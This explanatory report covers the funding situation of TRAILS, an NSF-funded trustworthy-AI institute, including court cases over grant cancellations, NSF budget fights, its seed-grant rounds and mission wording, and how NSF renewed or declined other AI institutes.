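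On November 16, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal. No justice publicly dissented, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court rebuffs Trump administration appeal over DEI funding cuts* (2026). The lawsuit continues, and both sides have asked Lin for a final judgment. The government made its request in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants' Cross Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

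The administration argues that it need not keep paying for research that no longer fits its priorities. It told the Supreme Court that the grants would force taxpayers to fund ideologies "their public stewards reject," according to Lotz's *SCOTUS gives DEI a boost after national assault* (2026). This argument has some force, because voters elect presidents partly to change what the government pays for. The researchers reply that an agency has wide discretion when it chooses what to fund, but may not cancel an award because it dislikes the recipient's viewpoint.

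If courts accept that distinction, it would protect TRAILS more before its award ends in May 2028 than after. NSF would need a lawful reason to cancel the current award, but would have much more freedom to turn down an application for a second term. Lin's order in California covers only University of California researchers. Federal courts in Maryland are in a different circuit, so they do not have to follow the Ninth Circuit's rulings, and the Supreme Court's refusal to take the case set no national precedent.

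A Massachusetts ruling fits TRAILS's circumstances more closely. On July 17, 2026, Judge Indira Talwani held that agencies may not end an award solely because of priorities they adopted after making it, according to National Law Review's *No Take-Backs* (2026). Twenty states and other plaintiffs had sued NSF and other agencies in the case, The College Investor reported. TRAILS won its award in 2023, two years before NSF announced its new priorities, so Talwani's reasoning would count against a cancellation on those grounds. However, her ruling does not restore any canceled money, and agencies can still apply new priorities to future awards.

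### Smaller budgets, with an exception for AI

Funding pressure affected researchers in every field. For fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, the president asked Congress for $3.9 billion for NSF, a cut of 56.9%. Congress instead appropriated a reported $8.75 billion, more than twice the request and about 3% less than NSF had before.

Congress's decision made a general collapse of NSF's grants much less likely but did not guarantee that universities would receive the money. In the California case, NSF admitted that it had not moved the money from canceled grants into other grant programs. In mid-2026 there were also reports that the administration was withholding NSF funds. Such delays could hurt TRAILS even without a decision against it.

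The administration proposed another deep cut to NSF for 2027. Such requests can do some harm even when Congress rejects them, because a university unsure whether next year's installment will arrive may put off hiring a researcher or admitting a doctoral student.

The White House also proposed cutting NIST's 2026 budget by $325 million. This was probably a smaller danger to TRAILS, because NIST had already planned to contribute nothing to the AI institutes in 2025. The greater loss might be NIST's practical help with measuring trustworthiness.

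AI fared much better than most of science in these plans. The White House's budget outline for 2026 would have kept NSF's spending on AI and quantum research at its existing level. Because the agency's total budget would have fallen by more than half, AI's share would have more than doubled. NSF's 2025 guidance also listed AI among the administration's priorities, along with quantum information science, biotechnology and research that turns discoveries into products.

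A steady AI budget does not necessarily protect every AI institute, since NSF could spend the money on computing facilities or new institutes. The program continued, and the institutes for AI assistants and rehabilitation won awards in 2025 and 2026. Both have a more obvious practical use than much of TRAILS's work.

The administration's AI priorities also matched some of TRAILS's work and conflicted with other parts. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, called for research to make AI systems easier to interpret, control and rely on, which is close to what TRAILS's technical group does. It also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation and DEI from its guidelines for managing AI risks.

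## What happened to TRAILS and to the other institutes?

There is no record that NSF terminated, paused or cut the TRAILS award. NSF had apparently committed most of the $20 million by September 2025, and the institute was still making new grants in August 2026. But its stated mission changed in 2025, and at least one of its leaders lost other federal funding. Elsewhere in the program, NSF has renewed at least seven institutes since mid-2025 and turned down one, the Oklahoma weather institute AI2ES.

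### The federal award

According to HigherGov, NSF had committed $17.19 million to TRAILS as of September 10, 2025, up from $2.25 million at the start. HigherGov lists the award as ongoing, with its end date unchanged. By these figures, NSF had committed 86% of the expected total when only 45% of the five-year award period had passed.

The University of Maryland's project page lists $7.6 million, which seems to contradict this. HigherGov also lists that figure, but only as the amount it links to a particular NSF budget account, so $17.19 million is probably the better guide to the total. If $7.6 million were the total, NSF would be a little behind an even pace, but that would not be a cut.

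NSF also funds iSAT, the classroom AI institute at the University of Colorado, in stages. It renewed the institute for an expected $20 million starting in September 2025 and had committed $8 million of that by June 2026, according to AI Analytics' *AI Institute for Student AI Teaming*.

A university can still lose money that NSF has committed if the agency terminates the award before the university spends it. NSF canceled a University System of Maryland grant to study a program for underrepresented college students when $1.7 million was left, according to Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025*.

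It is unclear whether NSF has added the last $2.8 million for TRAILS since September 2025. A late installment could easily go unreported, so the lack of bad news is better evidence against a termination than against a delay. Grant Witness, which supplied Science News with its data, tracks terminated grants and is a good place to check for a cancellation.

### Smaller rounds of seed grants

TRAILS has announced four rounds of seed grants. They come to about $3.45 million, or 17% of the federal award.

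| Announced | Grants | Total | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 8 | $1.5 million | $188,000 |
| September 2024 | 5 | $685,000 | $137,000 |
| July 2025 | 7 | $750,000 | $107,000 |
| August 2026 | 5 | $515,000 | $103,000 |

TRAILS's seed funding fell by about two-thirds between 2024 and 2025. The yearly totals in *GW Researchers Receive New Grants to Study Applications of Trustworthy AI*, a student newspaper article that TRAILS republished, show a drop of half because they leave out the September 2024 round. UMIACS's *TRAILS AI Institute Announces Second Round of Seed Funding* (2024) gives the amount for that round.

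David Broniatowski, the deputy director, told the newspaper that the decline reflects "a gradual transition" from trying out new ideas to "sustained investments" in projects that have shown promise. This is plausible, because an institute with a fixed budget and an end date has good reason to start most of its new projects early. The largest drop between rounds also came in 2024, before Trump returned to office, so his administration's policies can't have caused it.

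The seed totals can't confirm Broniatowski's account, however, because they leave out TRAILS' spending on longer projects and some small grants. GW Engineering's *TRAILS Announces Broader Impact Awards to Empower Trustworthy AI Leaders* (2026) reports that the institute announced 11 awards of up to $25,000 each for education and outreach in March 2026. Those would add at most $275,000, bringing the year's small grants to about $790,000, slightly more than the 2025 seed round.

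### A new mission statement

The mission TRAILS announced in 2023 emphasized ethics, human rights and marginalized communities over technological innovation. When it announced its July 2025 grants, TRAILS (2025) instead described its goal as a practice of AI that "encourages tech innovation and competitiveness" through science focused on "human rights and human flourishing".

The 2025 statement still mentions human rights but no longer mentions ethics or marginalized communities. The biggest change is to innovation, which the 2023 statement described as driving AI too much and the 2025 statement describes as something for the institute to encourage.

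The new terms resemble those of President Trump's January 2025 executive order on AI, which aimed to "promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". Judging by the resemblance and the timing, TRAILS probably chose its words with the new administration in mind, although "human flourishing" was a common phrase in ethics long before the order.

The institute's projects changed less than its mission statement did. In the July 2025 funding round, TRAILS funded researchers from Maryland and Morgan State to work with young people, parents and teachers on how communities define AI literacy. In the August 2026 round, it funded a certificate in public health AI that students will help design. TRAILS said the certificate would prepare "a more diverse workforce".

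Morgan State University also reported a $25,000 TRAILS award to Elizabeth Morgan for "Artificial Intelligence for Inclusion and Access", probably one of the 11 outreach awards. The title suggests that TRAILS was not trying to evade keyword searches.

Two subjects disappeared from the project descriptions. In September 2024, TRAILS funded a study of how people interpret health misinformation from chatbots and another on educational disparities related to race and ZIP code, according to Maryland Today's *New AI Seed Grants Support Trustworthy Tech*. None of the 12 seed projects from 2025 and 2026 is described as being about misinformation or racial disparities, both risky subjects under NSF's 2025 priorities. Researchers may have avoided these subjects or may just have had other ideas, and 12 projects are too few to tell which.

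### Other grants and outside support

By May 2025 the government had canceled or paused 70 grants at the University of Maryland, worth about $12 million in total, the university's president told the student newspaper, The Diamondback (2025). The grants came from NSF, the National Institutes of Health, the Education Department and other agencies. They averaged about $170,000, so the loss of a much larger grant like TRAILS would have stood out.

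Katie Shilton, who led TRAILS's work on social values when the institute began, was one of the researchers affected. She told The Diamondback she had heard that her work no longer fit the agency's priorities. This was probably not about the TRAILS award, whose lead investigator is Hal Daumé and which HigherGov still listed as ongoing four months later. Shilton also remained active in the institute and is on one of the teams that won a seed grant in August 2026.

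The cuts affected how the University of Maryland managed its remaining awards. In *Federal Funding Updates*, its research office tells staff to watch the balance of committed money closely "to avoid deficits while awaiting future obligations", advice that also applies to TRAILS.

TRAILS has also attracted support from outside the government. In April 2026 George Washington University announced a Trustworthy AI Initiative, the first major research project under its new strategic framework. Broniatowski called TRAILS "deeply aligned" with that framework. The initiative makes research on trustworthy AI more likely to continue at George Washington whatever NSF decides, but it does not replace a federal award shared by four universities.

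The September 2024 project on educational disparities set out to adapt AI teaching tools, first built for core subjects, to music, art and physical education. It led to a series of further grants. The largest, $4.5 million from the Gates and Walton foundations to improve AI tools for math instruction, is more than all four rounds of seed funding combined. However, it pays for a particular line of research and would not cover the institute's staff or its other projects.

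### The institute that NSF did not renew

In June 2025 NSF emailed Amy McGovern, the director of AI2ES, that it would not renew her institute. AI2ES had received about $20 million over five years and had hoped for $20 million more. The decision "destroys AI2ES," she said in FedScoop's *An AI weather lab lost NSF funding*, because smaller grants to one or two researchers could not hold together a team from seven universities. NSF gave the institute a no-cost extension, another year to spend what was left of the original award.

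NSF did not explain its decision publicly. A spokesperson thanked the early institutes for their work, called the program "a key part" of the administration's AI strategy, and said more awards were possible if Congress provided the money.

The White House budget office said more bluntly that the institute had "wasted taxpayer funds to place climate change hysteria in AI models", according to Riddle's NPR report, *The federal government ends funding for an ambitious AI project*. Much of the institute's work was more practical than that. One of its systems predicts when cold water will stun sea turtles off the Texas coast, so that officials can close a bay to boats for less time.

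The remark is good evidence that the White House disliked AI2ES, but weaker evidence of why NSF turned it down, because the budget office made it months later in answer to a reporter's question. Kevin Johnson, who had recently left NSF, didn't know the reason but told Riddle that the agency might have been preparing for a smaller budget. He said the threat of cuts had definitely affected decisions in his own division. Reviewers may also have preferred other proposals.

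### The institutes that NSF renewed

On July 29, 2025, NSF announced $100 million for five institutes and the program's coordinating hub, with contributions from Capital One and Intel. Three of the five awards were renewals, according to NSF AIVO. In 2026, NSF renewed more institutes and funded one new one.

| Institute | First award | NSF's decision | New award |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI2ES, weather (Oklahoma) | 2020 | Not renewed, June 2025 | None |
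| IFML, machine learning (Texas) | 2020 | Renewed, July 2025 | Part of the $100 million |
| iSAT, classroom AI (Colorado) | 2020 | Renewed, July 2025 | $20 million |
| MMLI, chemistry (Illinois) | 2020 | Renewed, July 2025 | Part of the $100 million |
| IAIFI, physics (MIT) | 2020 | Renewed, June 2026 | $24.9 million |
| AI4OPT, optimization (Georgia Tech) | 2021 | Renewed, September 2026 | $20 million |
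| AI-ALOE, adult education (Georgia Tech) | 2021 | Renewed, by October 2026 | $18.4 million |
| Dynamic Systems, engineering (Washington) | 2021 | Renewed, by October 2026 | $20 million |
| ARIA, AI assistants (Brown) | 2025 | New | Part of the $100 million |
| AI-MI, materials (Cornell) | 2025 | New | Part of the $100 million |
| HAIC, rehabilitation (Delaware) | 2026 | New | $21.5 million |

The physics institute's annual funding rose from $4 million to $4.98 million, according to MIT News' *NSF renews support for MIT-led AI and physics institute*. It won its renewal almost a year after the other institutes from 2020, so a long wait does not always end in a refusal. The date of that decision and the details for AI4OPT come from *NSF Renewed Two AI Institutes and Let a Third Die* (2026), a blog post by Granted, which sells grant-writing software.

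NSF has now renewed four of the five institutes that NSF itself funded in the program's first year, and at least three of the 11 it announced in 2021. These figures may make the odds of renewal look better than they are, because universities publicize renewals and have little reason to publicize refusals.

Many of the renewed institutes had large numbers of users or an obvious economic purpose. The adult education institute had reached more than 50,000 learners in over 500 courses. It will now study how workers adapt their skills as technology changes, and expects to reach up to 370,000 people over its two terms, according to Johnson's *$18.4M NSF Renewal Expands AI-ALOE's Mission* (2026). The engineering institute hopes to make airplanes and wind turbines cheaper to design and test, according to UH News' *$20M grant renews UH role in AI research to improve engineering design* (2026).

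An institute could work on social questions and still receive an award. One of AI4OPT's research areas for its second term is responsible AI for decision making. But none of the renewed institutes focuses mainly on AI governance, so TRAILS has no close precedent. AI2ES shared TRAILS's interest in trust, but the budget office attacked that institute over climate change.

### A second term for TRAILS

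TRAILS should already be preparing its case for renewal. According to Granted, an institute talks to its NSF program officer in the fourth year of its award and files a renewal proposal by the end of October in the fifth. Outside experts then review the proposal, and a decision takes about six months. TRAILS began its fourth year in June 2026, so its proposal would be due by the end of October 2027. It could expect an answer around April 2028, a month before its funding is due to end and while the current administration is still in office.

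Reviewers may also see the institute's annual reports, according to Granted. If so, how TRAILS describes its work to NSF now could affect its chances later. It has some results to show, such as its study of trust in chatbots. TRAILS would find it harder to show that its work had changed how companies build AI or how governments regulate it, which was the original ambition.

The subject is still within NSF's stated interests. In September 2026 the president issued an order promoting the term "super intelligence", and NSF has begun using it in place of "artificial intelligence". The agency's main page on the field, *Super Intelligence*, still lists the AI institutes and says that NSF funds research on the "economic and societal implications" of the technology's spread.

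If NSF declines to renew TRAILS, the institute may not be able to compete again as a new applicant. As of September 2026, NSF had no open competition for new institutes and had not announced another, according to Granted. TRAILS could ask for a no-cost extension like the one AI2ES received. An extension would help most if the institute still had money left in May 2028, so a cautious director might start saving before NSF decides.
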